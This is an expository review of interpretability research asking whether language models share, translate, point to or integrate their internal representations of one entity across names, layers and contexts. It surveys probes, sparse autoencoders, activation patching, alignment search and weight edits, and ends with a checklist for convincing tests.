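# Whether neural networks link their internal representations of the same entity across contexts

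## What would it mean for representations of one entity to be linked?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In that text, the same city appears as "Paris", "the French capital" and "the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics". Each time, the network computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states, and predicts the next word from them alone. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's output by studying these states. One open problem in the field is whether the states a network computes for the same person, city or object in different contexts are related.

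Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point out that a person who reads about the Olympic host city, and separately about "the center of political change during the French Revolution", thinks of Paris both times, although one description brings sport to mind and the other history. They conjecture that the networks behind current language models do not learn this kind of consistency well. Testing this conjecture requires deciding what would count as a link, which requires some knowledge of how the networks work.

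### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a rare name such as "Mandelbrot" may come apart into four. It looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

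$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors at all token positions after that layer (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). Attn is attention, which moves information between positions; in a language model of this type each position can draw only on itself and on earlier ones. MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately and seems to do much of the retrieval of stored facts. Since both parts add their output to what was already there, the vector at a position is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have written since. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position for one input. In Llama-2-7B, a model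 that Meta released in 2023, it has 4,096 numbers.

In the sentence "The French capital was crowded", the token "capital" starts with the same vector as in "venture capital", and nothing in that vector is about Paris. Attention can then bring in "French", and the MLPs can add information associated with "French capital", so after some layers the activation at "capital" may hold information about Paris. The activation at "The" cannot, because "The" comes before the words that identify the city. Researchers therefore usually look for an entity at the last token of its name. This convention is imperfect. When Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, 2025) tried to regenerate whole names from that one activation, their best models succeeded for about 65% of the names.

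After the last layer, a final step turns the activation at each position into scores for the possible next tokens. The residual stream therefore has to carry information about both the text so far and the token likely to come next. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in", the activation at "in" must favour "Paris" as the next token by the upper layers, so the network represents Paris as a prediction even though the text has not mentioned the city.

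### Features and superposition

Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Much current work assumes instead that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector that represents one property, such as being a city or being in France, and $a_i$ is how strongly that property is present. These directions are called *features*. If they are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of $x$ with $v_i$ approximately recovers $a_i$. There may be more features than dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, and their overlap causes little error as long as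 few features are active at once. To find features, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that some representations are not linear.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, shows that interpretability papers use the word both for items inside a network and for properties of the world. The essay recommends a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science between a representation's *content*, which is what it represents, and its *vehicle*, which is the internal item that does the representing. For a representation of Paris, the content is the city and the vehicle is some vector or set of vectors. The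 open problem is whether one content has one vehicle or several, and, if several, whether anything connects them.

Definitions do not settle this. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify again in different contexts, and a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the concept and causally affects its expression. They add that a network may have many such structures for the same concept. Even if an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, Paris may not have a direction of its own. Its activation might instead combine features for cities, France and capitals in a way that no other place quite does. Activations for different cities could then overlap a good deal, as those for Paris and Lyon presumably would.

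### Entities and mentions

An *entity* is a particular thing in the world, such as a person, city or company, rather than a general property or kind. A *mention* is one occurrence of words or image content that stands for an entity. Entities and mentions do not match one to one, and Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of mismatch in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*.

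Mention ambiguity occurs when one name can refer to several entities. "Paris" usually refers to the city in France, but it can also refer to a prince of Troy, a town in Texas or Paris Hilton. "Oxford" can refer to the university or the place. Sakata and colleagues measure ambiguity by the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to entity $i$. A name that refers to only one entity scores 0. With base-2 logarithms, a name split equally between two entities scores 1, and a name split 98 to 2 scores about 0.14.

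Mention variability means that one entity has several names, as when "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team. The score here is the number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other, divided by the length of the longer name and averaged over all pairs of the entity's names. It measures only differences in spelling, which limits its use for descriptions. Linking "Paris" to "the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics" depends on where those Games took place, and a network that never learned this cannot make the link, however it arranges its vectors.

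A network that gave every string of letters one fixed vector would wrongly merge Paris the city with Paris the Trojan prince, and wrongly separate "Paris" from "the French capital". Real networks fail less consistently. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia-12B, an openly documented research model, correctly answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's.

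### How contexts differ

*Context* here means whatever varies between two occasions on which a network represents an entity. The wording may vary, as between "Paris" and "the French capital". The question may be about the city's population or its river, and researchers call the attribute that a factual question is about the *relation*. The language may be Italian, with "Parigi" in place of "Paris", or the input may be a photograph instead of text. Within a single run, the activation at the same token differs between layer 5 and layer 25. The network may have read a mention of the city or be about to predict one. A mention may also come first in a text or fifth, after several other cities.

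The answer for one of these may not hold for the others. For example, a model could have the same vector for "Paris" and "Parigi", while its representations of Paris as an input and Paris as a predicted output have nothing in common. Wang and Sun suspect a gap between input and output representations because the former form in the lower layers and the latter in the upper ones.

### Four kinds of link

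The simplest link is a *shared representation*, in which the same vector or feature stands for the entity in both contexts. If "Paris" and "the French capital" both lead to activations with a strong component along one Paris direction, the two mentions share a representation. Sharing comes in degrees. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that learns to tell squares from circles using only red items and is then tested on blue ones. In the simplified networks it studies, the classifier succeeds on blue items exactly to the extent that the square-versus-circle directions for red and blue items align. A cosine similarity of 1 between the two directions means perfect transfer, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the classifier points the wrong way.

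In a *translatable representation* the vectors differ, but one regular mapping turns one into the other for many entities. Wattenberg and Viégas show that this could happen if a layer adds to each token some information about the previous token, multiplied by a matrix $A$. Paris then has the vector $v$ as the current word and $Av$ as the previous word, and the two vectors may be almost perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder would list them as separate features, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo features". The mapping has to work for many entities because some matrix will turn any one nonzero vector into any other. It would be informative if the matrix that works for Paris also worked for Rome and Nairobi. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) similarly treats concepts as stable geometric objects and contexts as operations on them.

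An *in-context pointer* is a temporary marker that ties several mentions or attributes to one individual within a single input. For example, in a text that begins "The square is red", a model may attach a code for "first entity" to both "square" and "red", then use the matching code to get from one to the other. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports this strategy from earlier work, and *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also finds that models address the facts stated in a text by their order of mention. If a story opens with Anna flying to Paris and Ben flying to Rome, such codes would link Anna to Paris. The code doesn't need to contain any information about Paris. Wattenberg and Viégas note that such identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, provided that different individuals get clearly different ones.

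*Integration* means that what a model learns about the entity in one context, or what someone alters there, takes effect in others. Suppose a model is trained on new sentences that report the election of a mayor and always call the city "Paris". If the model can then name the mayor of "the French capital", it has integrated the fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) applies this standard to deliberate alterations. If an edit changes the model's answer about who the musician Prince's sibling is, the model should also give the new answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" and for the founder of Paisley Park Records, but its answer about Prince's mother should not change. Of the four links, integration comes closest to what some philosophers call a mental file, a single item in the mind that collects the information taken to be about one object.

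For any one pair of contexts, a representation is by definition either shared or merely translatable. Apart from that, the kinds of link are independent, and it is easy to construct a model that has one without the others. Two names could activate the same Paris feature while the news about the mayor is stored in weights that respond only to the spelling "Paris", in which case the representation is shared but the information is not integrated. An outside observer who knows the matrix $A$ could translate perfectly between $v$ and $Av$ even if no later layer of the network uses the relation. A pointer can track a dog called Paris through a short story about which the model has no prior information, and nothing of the pointer remains when the text ends.

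There is evidence for integration without a shared vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies models that learn to use a codename, "City 12345", as a stand-in for London. The experimenters trained a single vector to add to the activation at the end of the codename. Adding the average activation for London minus the activation for the codename also worked well in early layers. But the trained vector was usually very different from this one, and repeated training runs produced vectors with little similarity to each other. This shows that a codename can take on a city's role without having the city's vector at the point where the trained vector is added. Later layers may still bring these vectors together, so the model could have a shared representation of London there.

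### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Researchers examine and control networks with tools built from a limited set of inputs. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to extract one piece of information from activations. A *steering vector* is a direction added to activations to change the output in a particular way. An *edit* alters the network's weights to change a stored fact. Researchers who build one of these tools from sentences that contain "Paris" will want it to work when the text says "the French capital", and how far they can rely on it depends on the kind of link. If the representation is shared, a probe should work unchanged. If it is translatable, the probe should work after the right transformation but may not work at all without it. A pointer can be relied on only within one text, and only integration gives reason to expect an edit to hold in other contexts.

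Evidence on whether probes and steering vectors transfer across contexts is mixed. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes for relations between words on Llama 3.1, then changed the prompt format. Mean accuracy fell by 25% with one new format and 17% with another, but peak accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the information was still there and the probes had become badly calibrated for reading it. Steering vectors seem to transfer less well. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), 36 vectors derived from prompts that asked for a certain style lost much of their effect on summaries and emails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) considers context-dependent geometry as one of several explanations for such failures.

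*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) provides more direct evidence for that explanation. Using 50 concepts and models from four families, Shafran and Geva found that the direction that best promotes a concept in the output varies substantially between contexts, and that a direction that promotes the concept in one context can suppress it in another. Translatable representations offer one way to understand this. Wattenberg and Viégas speculate that if a network holds both $v$ and $Av$, a probe may detect $Av$ because it is a good indicator, while the downstream computation depends mainly on $v$. The best vector for detecting something would then be the wrong one for controlling it. Most of the measurements concern styles, relations and general concepts. They show that tools can fail to carry over between contexts, but not how often this happens with a particular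 city or person.

### From one representation to many

At one extreme, a network would have a single representation of each entity, which every mention would activate regardless of context. At the other, it would have a separate representation for each context, and its answers about "Paris" and "the French capital" would agree only if it had learned the same facts twice. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe both extremes for concepts in general. They call a representation *unified* if the network has one function for each capability and reuses it, and *fractured* if the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses separately in different contexts.

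Their evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws a single picture. One network that draws a skull was evolved in Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which pictures evolve without a fixed target. Another learned to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard training method. Although their pictures matched, the evolved network's internal organisation was unified or nearly so, while the trained network's was badly fractured. Correct output is therefore not enough to determine where a network lies between the extremes. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models are fractured in the same way.

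Other researchers take different positions on this range. Morand and colleagues posit entity representations that do not depend on the layer. Wang and Sun expect an entity's representations to be fragments that fail to connect when the model goes from reading the entity to predicting it. Nishida and colleagues conclude that factual recall is "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant", which puts it somewhere in the middle. All three views could be right, because the first concerns layers, the second roles, and the third names.

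## How can a link between representations be tested?

Researchers test for links either by observing activations or by changing something in the network and measuring the output. Observation can show that two activations are similar or hold the same information, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses what they share. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest, although the stronger ones also introduce new ways to get a false positive.

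### Similarity and clustering

The simplest test measures the angle between two activations $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Take an artificial network whose activations have four numbers. Entity A has the activation $(3,0,4,0)$ in context 1 and $(3,0,0,4)$ in context 2, and entity B has $(0,3,4,0)$ in context 1. The first two numbers depend on the entity and the last two on the context. All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine between A and A is $9/25 = 0.36$, while the cosine between A and B in context 1 is $16/25 = 0.64$. Raw similarity therefore pairs A with the wrong entity, because the context contributes more to each vector than the entity does. A clustering algorithm, which groups nearby activations, would sort these vectors by context for the same reason. (Sakata and colleagues use a clustering test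 of this general kind on names.)

Real activations do not come with labelled coordinates, so researchers have to estimate the context part. A common method is to average the activations of many entities in one context and subtract that average from each. Suppose B has $(0,3,0,4)$ in context 2. The averages are then $(1.5,1.5,4,0)$ and $(1.5,1.5,0,4)$, and subtracting them turns both activations of A into $(1.5,-1.5,0,0)$, with a cosine of 1. The cosine between A and B falls to $-1$, but this is uninformative with only two entities, because subtracting the average of two vectors always makes them opposites. The agreement between the two activations of A is a real result.

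Both averages must cover the same entities. If the sample from context 2 contained only A, the subtraction would leave A with a vector of zeros there. The method also assumes that context changes an entity's vector only by adding something to it. If context 2 instead swapped the first two numbers, so that A had $(0,3,0,4)$ and B had $(3,0,0,4)$, the centred activations of A in the two contexts would have a cosine of $-1$, even though one simple rule, swapping those two numbers, would translate every entity correctly.

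Cosine similarity is thus a test for a shared representation. To test for a translatable one, the experimenter fits a matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_{e} \lVert M h^{(1)}_e - h^{(2)}_e \rVert^2$$

where $h^{(1)}_e$ and $h^{(2)}_e$ are the activations for entity $e$ in the two contexts. The experimenter then applies $M$ to entities that played no part in the fitting, and checks whether each lands nearest to its own activation in context 2. The fit on the original entities proves very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some matrix will map 4,000 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any 4,000 targets, even if experimenters have paired them at random.

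### Probes across contexts

Training a probe picks out the directions that distinguish the entities, which removes part of the trouble with raw similarity. For two entities a typical probe is

$$p(A \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability. The experimenter fits $w$ and $b$ in context 1 and applies them unchanged in context 2. In the example, $w = (1,-1,0,0)$ and $b = 0$ give A a score of 3 and B a score of $-3$ in both contexts. The transfer succeeds because one direction separates the entities in both, which is evidence for a shared representation.

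A failed transfer is harder to interpret. If context 2 also added 4 to the first number of every activation, the scores would become 7 and 1. The probe would then mistake B for A, even though the scores would still differ by 6. Refitting $b$ alone would correct the error. The relation probes that lost accuracy under new prompt formats may have failed in a similar way.

A probe can also succeed in both contexts without identifying the entity. One that separates Paris from Tokyo may have learned only to detect European cities, so the test needs to include Lyon and Marseille among the alternatives. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers proposed several remedies, such as controlling for a probe's capacity to memorise, but never settled how complex a probe should be. Testing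 the probe in a second context gives some protection. So does training a probe on some entities to judge whether two activations represent the same one, then testing it on other entities. Neither method shows that any later layer uses the information.

### The same dictionary feature in both contexts

With a probe, the experimenter decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features, and the test is whether the same feature is active when the entity appears in either context. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the autoencoder as

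$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and its training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The second term of the loss penalises activity, often through the sum of the entries of $z$. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

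This pressure towards sparsity can hide a shared representation. In the example, a dictionary of four features might have one each for A, B, context 1 and context 2. It would represent A in context 1 as 3 units of "A" plus 4 units of "context 1", a total activity of 7. Another four-feature dictionary might have one feature for each combination of entity and context. It would represent the same vector as 5 units of "A in context 1". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours it. An experimenter who used it would find no feature active for A in both contexts, even though the activations still share a component.

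This is *feature splitting*, in which a dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. A hundred entities in two contexts need 102 features if entities and contexts have separate features, but 200 if each entity has its own feature in each context, so larger dictionaries have room for more splitting. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who found that features vary with dictionary size. *Feature absorption* produces a less regular gap. If the dictionary has a general feature for Paris and a special one for the Paris Olympics, the special feature may absorb the Paris component in texts about the Games, leaving the general feature inactive where one would expect it to be active.

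Dictionaries also depend on the random numbers, or seed, used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, meaning that those runs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The two figures do not conflict, because they come from different models, dictionaries and methods, but neither supports treating a single dictionary as the set of features the network itself uses.

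The unstable features in the GPT-2 study had little effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did less damage than removing the stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their being active less often. They also responded more often to fragments of spelling, which is a concern for a test that compares names. However, the unstable features of different runs spanned much the same subspaces, so the autoencoders seem to have divided up the same region in different ways. An experimenter who finds no common feature should therefore also compare the features' directions. In the example, the two split features for A have a cosine of 0.36, so comparing their directions reveals the overlap.

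A shared feature needs checking too, since it may stand for capitals in general. Plausible labels are not enough: Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers, which had learned nothing, still yielded plausible automatic descriptions. (Crosscoders, a variant that learns one dictionary for several layers, adapt the method to comparisons between layers.)

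### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, tests whether the network uses an activation in a particular way. The experimenter runs the model on a source text, stores an activation, and then substitutes it for an activation in a run on a base text. For example, the source might be "The French capital lies on the river" and the base "Rome lies on the river". If inserting the activation from "capital" at "Rome" makes the model continue with "Seine" instead of "Tiber", later layers can use that activation as they would use one that represents Paris. Repeating the experiment with "Paris" instead of "The French capital" in the source text shows whether the two mentions have the same effect.

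Equal effects do not prove that the vectors are the same, since later layers may treat different vectors the same way, as in the example of the codename for London. A failed patch is not conclusive either, because the base text may hold information about the entity at other positions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe two sentences that differ in two words. Patching either word alone at an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

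Replacing a whole activation also brings along everything else in it. To move only the entity, researchers patch a subspace, for which the formula is

$$h_b' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In the example, let B in context 2 be the base, A in context 1 the source, and the first two coordinates the subspace. The patch turns $(0,3,0,4)$ into $(3,0,0,4)$, which is exactly A in context 2. Patching the whole activation would have given $(3,0,4,0)$ and imported context 1 as well.

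Experimenters rarely know the right subspace beforehand. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds one by training. The experimenter writes down a simple causal model of the task, for instance "identify the city, then look up its river", and uses it to compute what the answer should be after each swap. Training then adjusts a map $\phi$, with the network's own weights frozen, until patches of the form

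$$h_b' = \phi^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\phi(h_b) + D\,\phi(h_s)\big)$$

produce those answers. $D$ selects the coordinates to swap after the map, and the usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. If a subspace learned from "Paris" and "Rome" also worked for their descriptions, this would be good evidence for a shared representation. One could test a translatable representation in the same way by applying a fitted matrix before the swap. For a pointer, the experimenter would swap the markers of two individuals within a single story and check whether their attributes change places.

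### How a learned alignment can go wrong

The map $\phi$ has to be restricted. Sutter and colleagues prove that without restrictions, any network that solves the task aligns perfectly with any algorithm, provided that each layer preserves all information about the input and can still lead to every output. Their experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached near-perfect accuracy on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to have learned the task. An alignment like this is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm, because a flexible map can produce it even when the network can't do the task.

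One safeguard against overfitting is to test the map on names that were not used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, accuracy was low, which showed that the map had overfitted. Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps, whose accuracy followed the model's own ability much more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this choice, noting that no pretrained large language model was known to realise a causal variable nonlinearly. But this is weak evidence, because most researchers search with linear tools.

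Linear patches can mislead as well, even along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ transmits the input. A probe could read $x$ from $h_1$ perfectly, but $h_1$ has no effect on the output. $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$. Judged by the output, the patch has changed the variable $x$, even though $h_3$ is still 1. The patch produces this output by using the difference in $h_1$ to make $h_2$ nonzero.

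Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about the mango. A direction that DAS found in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Replacing the entire activation of that MLP, which should have done at least as much, did not reduce the preference at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, reducing the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

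Some researchers dispute that this is an illusion. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wu and colleagues as replying that an intervention may legitimately use directions that have no effect by themselves. The toy network somewhat supports this reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would make the suspicious direction the genuine one, so the distinction there depends on the choice of coordinates. They answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. That seems a fair answer for the MLP, where patching the whole component gives independent evidence that the layer contributes little.

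Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a related failure that does not need a dormant direction. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female and has no outgoing connections. A patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls singular and plural verbs would make the subject's gender appear to determine the verb's number. They call the result a *parasite feature*, and DAS with linear maps found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. For entities, the corresponding error would combine a direction that distinguishes "Paris" from "Rome" by spelling with an unrelated one that promotes "Seine".

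Patching the whole activation provides a reference, because it involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching does. To see how a part can have more effect than the whole, let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the full change and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes

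$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top PP^\top \Delta + w^\top (I - PP^\top)\Delta$$

so the effect of the subspace and the effect of the remainder add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole scores 1 and the subspace 3, the remainder must push the output back by 2. Training that rewards ever larger effects will find subspaces with this property. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training target to the effect of the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine is somewhat inflated, since patching the full residual stream scored 123.6% against its 140.7%.

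### Activations outside the normal range

All these interventions rely on the network treating a patched activation as it would a natural one. This holds in the four-number example, because the patch produces an activation that A naturally has in context 2, but it does not hold in general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. If a patch combines the first coordinate of a point at the right edge with the second coordinate of a point at the top edge, the result lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also tests three popular methods on real models, including sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than natural variation would explain.

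Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive or negative, an unusual positive value has the same effect as a typical one. Grant and colleagues construct a worse case with two classes of input. Natural activations for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those for class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, the vector that should turn B into A. Adding it to the first class B activation makes the network answer "A", but only by activating a unit in the next layer that no natural input of either class activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation back among the natural ones for class A, the network no longer changed its answer to "A".

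The same kind of departure from natural activations can have no effect in one context and alter the output in another, which complicates research that compares contexts. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far altered activations lie from natural ones and repeating each intervention in varied contexts. They also added a penalty to the training of DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on artificial data, they trained one alignment in the usual way and another with only a modified form of the penalty. The distance from natural activations was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Their accuracy was nearly equal, but the second worked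 better on classes outside the training set. Grant and colleagues note that staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

### Adding a recorded change to a new prompt

Another kind of intervention transfers a difference. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, replace one entity $a$ by another entity $e$ in a source question $s$ and record how the activations at layer $\ell$ change:

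$$\Delta_{s,e} = H_\ell(s,e) - H_\ell(s,a)$$

They add $\Delta_{s,e}$ to the activations for a different question about $a$, the target, and let the remaining layers run. In the four-number example, subtracting B from A in context 1 gives $(3,-3,0,0)$, and adding this to B in context 2 gives A in context 2. The subtraction removes the context, provided that the activations are the sum of a context part and an entity part.

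Many experiments would stop at whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues instead compare the effect with a measured reference, which they obtain by replacing the entity in the target question itself. One of their replacements turns SLIB, a software library, into JDeveloper, whose developer is Oracle Corporation and whose programming language is Java. For a question about the developer they compute

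$$c = \log p(\text{Oracle Corporation}) - \log p(\text{Java})$$

before and after the real replacement, which gives the true change $\delta c$. The transferred activations give a predicted change $\widehat{\delta c}$, with an error of $|\widehat{\delta c} - \delta c|$. If the true change is 3 and the prediction 2, the error is 1. Predicting no change at all would have had an error of 3, so the transfer has removed two thirds of it.

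Even an accurate prediction may not depend on the target question, because the transferred change might promote "Oracle Corporation" as the answer to any question. Chen and colleagues therefore use two target questions, one about the developer and one about the language, and reverse the order of the answers in $c$ for the second. Half the sum of the two changes in $c$, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta c_1 + \delta c_2)$, is the part specific to each question, and half their difference, $h = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta c_1 - \delta c_2)$, is the part common to both.

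If both questions move towards "Oracle Corporation" by 2, then $\delta c_1 = 2$ and $\delta c_2 = -2$, so $s = 0$ and $h = 2$. If each moves by 2 towards its own answer, then $s = 2$ and $h = 0$. A good prediction of $s$ suggests that the layers processing the target question have extracted the appropriate fact from the transferred representation.

Chen and colleagues compare the transfer with making no change, applying the change recorded for a different replacement, adding random perturbations of the same size, and directly copying the change in the source's output scores. They also repeat the study on two sets of new entities. Only transfers at layers after the first layer's input are informative, because the entity has the same tokens in both questions and a carefully aligned transfer at that input succeeds by construction. Since most of the observed values of $s$ were positive, a constant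 push towards each question's own answer would have passed their simplest test of selectivity. They therefore rely more on the size of the improvement and on the comparison with other replacements. They found partial transfer, which suggests a representation that the network can use for different questions, but the method cannot show integration because it does not change the network's stored knowledge.

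### Changing the weights

Testing for integration requires a change in what the model has learned. One way is further training, as in the example of the new mayor of Paris. Another is a rank-one edit, which changes a weight matrix $W$ by a single pair of vectors:

$$W' = W + u b^\top, \qquad W'h = Wh + (b^\top h)\,u$$

For any activation $h$ that enters the matrix, the edit adds the vector $u$ in proportion to $b^\top h$, so $b$ determines how strongly the edit affects each activation. Suppose the experimenter edits a fact about A using its activation in context 1, and sets $b = (3,0,4,0)/25$ so that the edit has strength 1 there. The strength is then 0.36 for A in context 2 and 0.64 for B in context 1. The edit would affect B in context 1 more than A in context 2, for the same reason that the raw cosine failed. With $b = (1/3,0,0,0)$, the strength is 1 for A in both contexts and 0 for B.

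When an edit fails to spread, the network may lack a link or the experimenter may have chosen a poor $b$. Cohen and colleagues found that edits often fail to change logically related facts. Successful edits also call for caution. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, so an edit, like a patch, can work through a dormant pathway. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing can succeed in weights where the fact does not seem to be stored.

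A test of integration must use wordings or questions that were not used in the edit or the training. It must also check that answers about other entities have not changed, because a model that learns of a new mayor of Paris and then gives the same mayor for Lyon has learned to repeat a name. The model should also answer immediately. If it can first write that the French capital is Paris, it may find the new fact through its own text, without any link between its internal representations of "Paris" and "the French capital".

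### What a convincing test must include

- The link in question, stated in advance. A cosine or a probe can support a claim of sharing, but a claim of integration needs a change in what the model has learned.
- Several entities of the same kind, each in every context, so that neither the context nor a general property such as being a capital can explain the result.
- Entities and names held out from the fitting of every probe, matrix, subspace or dictionary comparison.
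- A control with a different entity and a control with a random change of the same size.
- The same analysis on a network with random weights, where any link that seems to depend on learned facts must come from the method.
- A measured reference response, from patching the whole activation or from replacing the entity in the text itself. An effect larger than the reference is a warning sign.
- A report of how far altered activations lie from natural ones, with the intervention repeated in more than one context.
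- Repeated runs with different seeds and, for sparse autoencoders, different dictionary sizes.

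## Do different names and descriptions lead to the same representation?

Language models receive most names as more than one token, so a model has to combine the tokens before it can link the name to other names for the same entity. In the news articles that Morand and colleagues used as test data, 87% of the names consist of two or more tokens.

### How a model assembles a name

No single token of "Space Needle" identifies the tower in Seattle. "Space" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station", and its activation cannot depend on the words that follow. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) suggests that this is why Meng and colleagues found facts about the Space Needle concentrated at the name's last token, "le". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) summarises a similar result by Geva and colleagues, in which the early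 layers of models combined the tokens of "Beats Music" into a representation of it.

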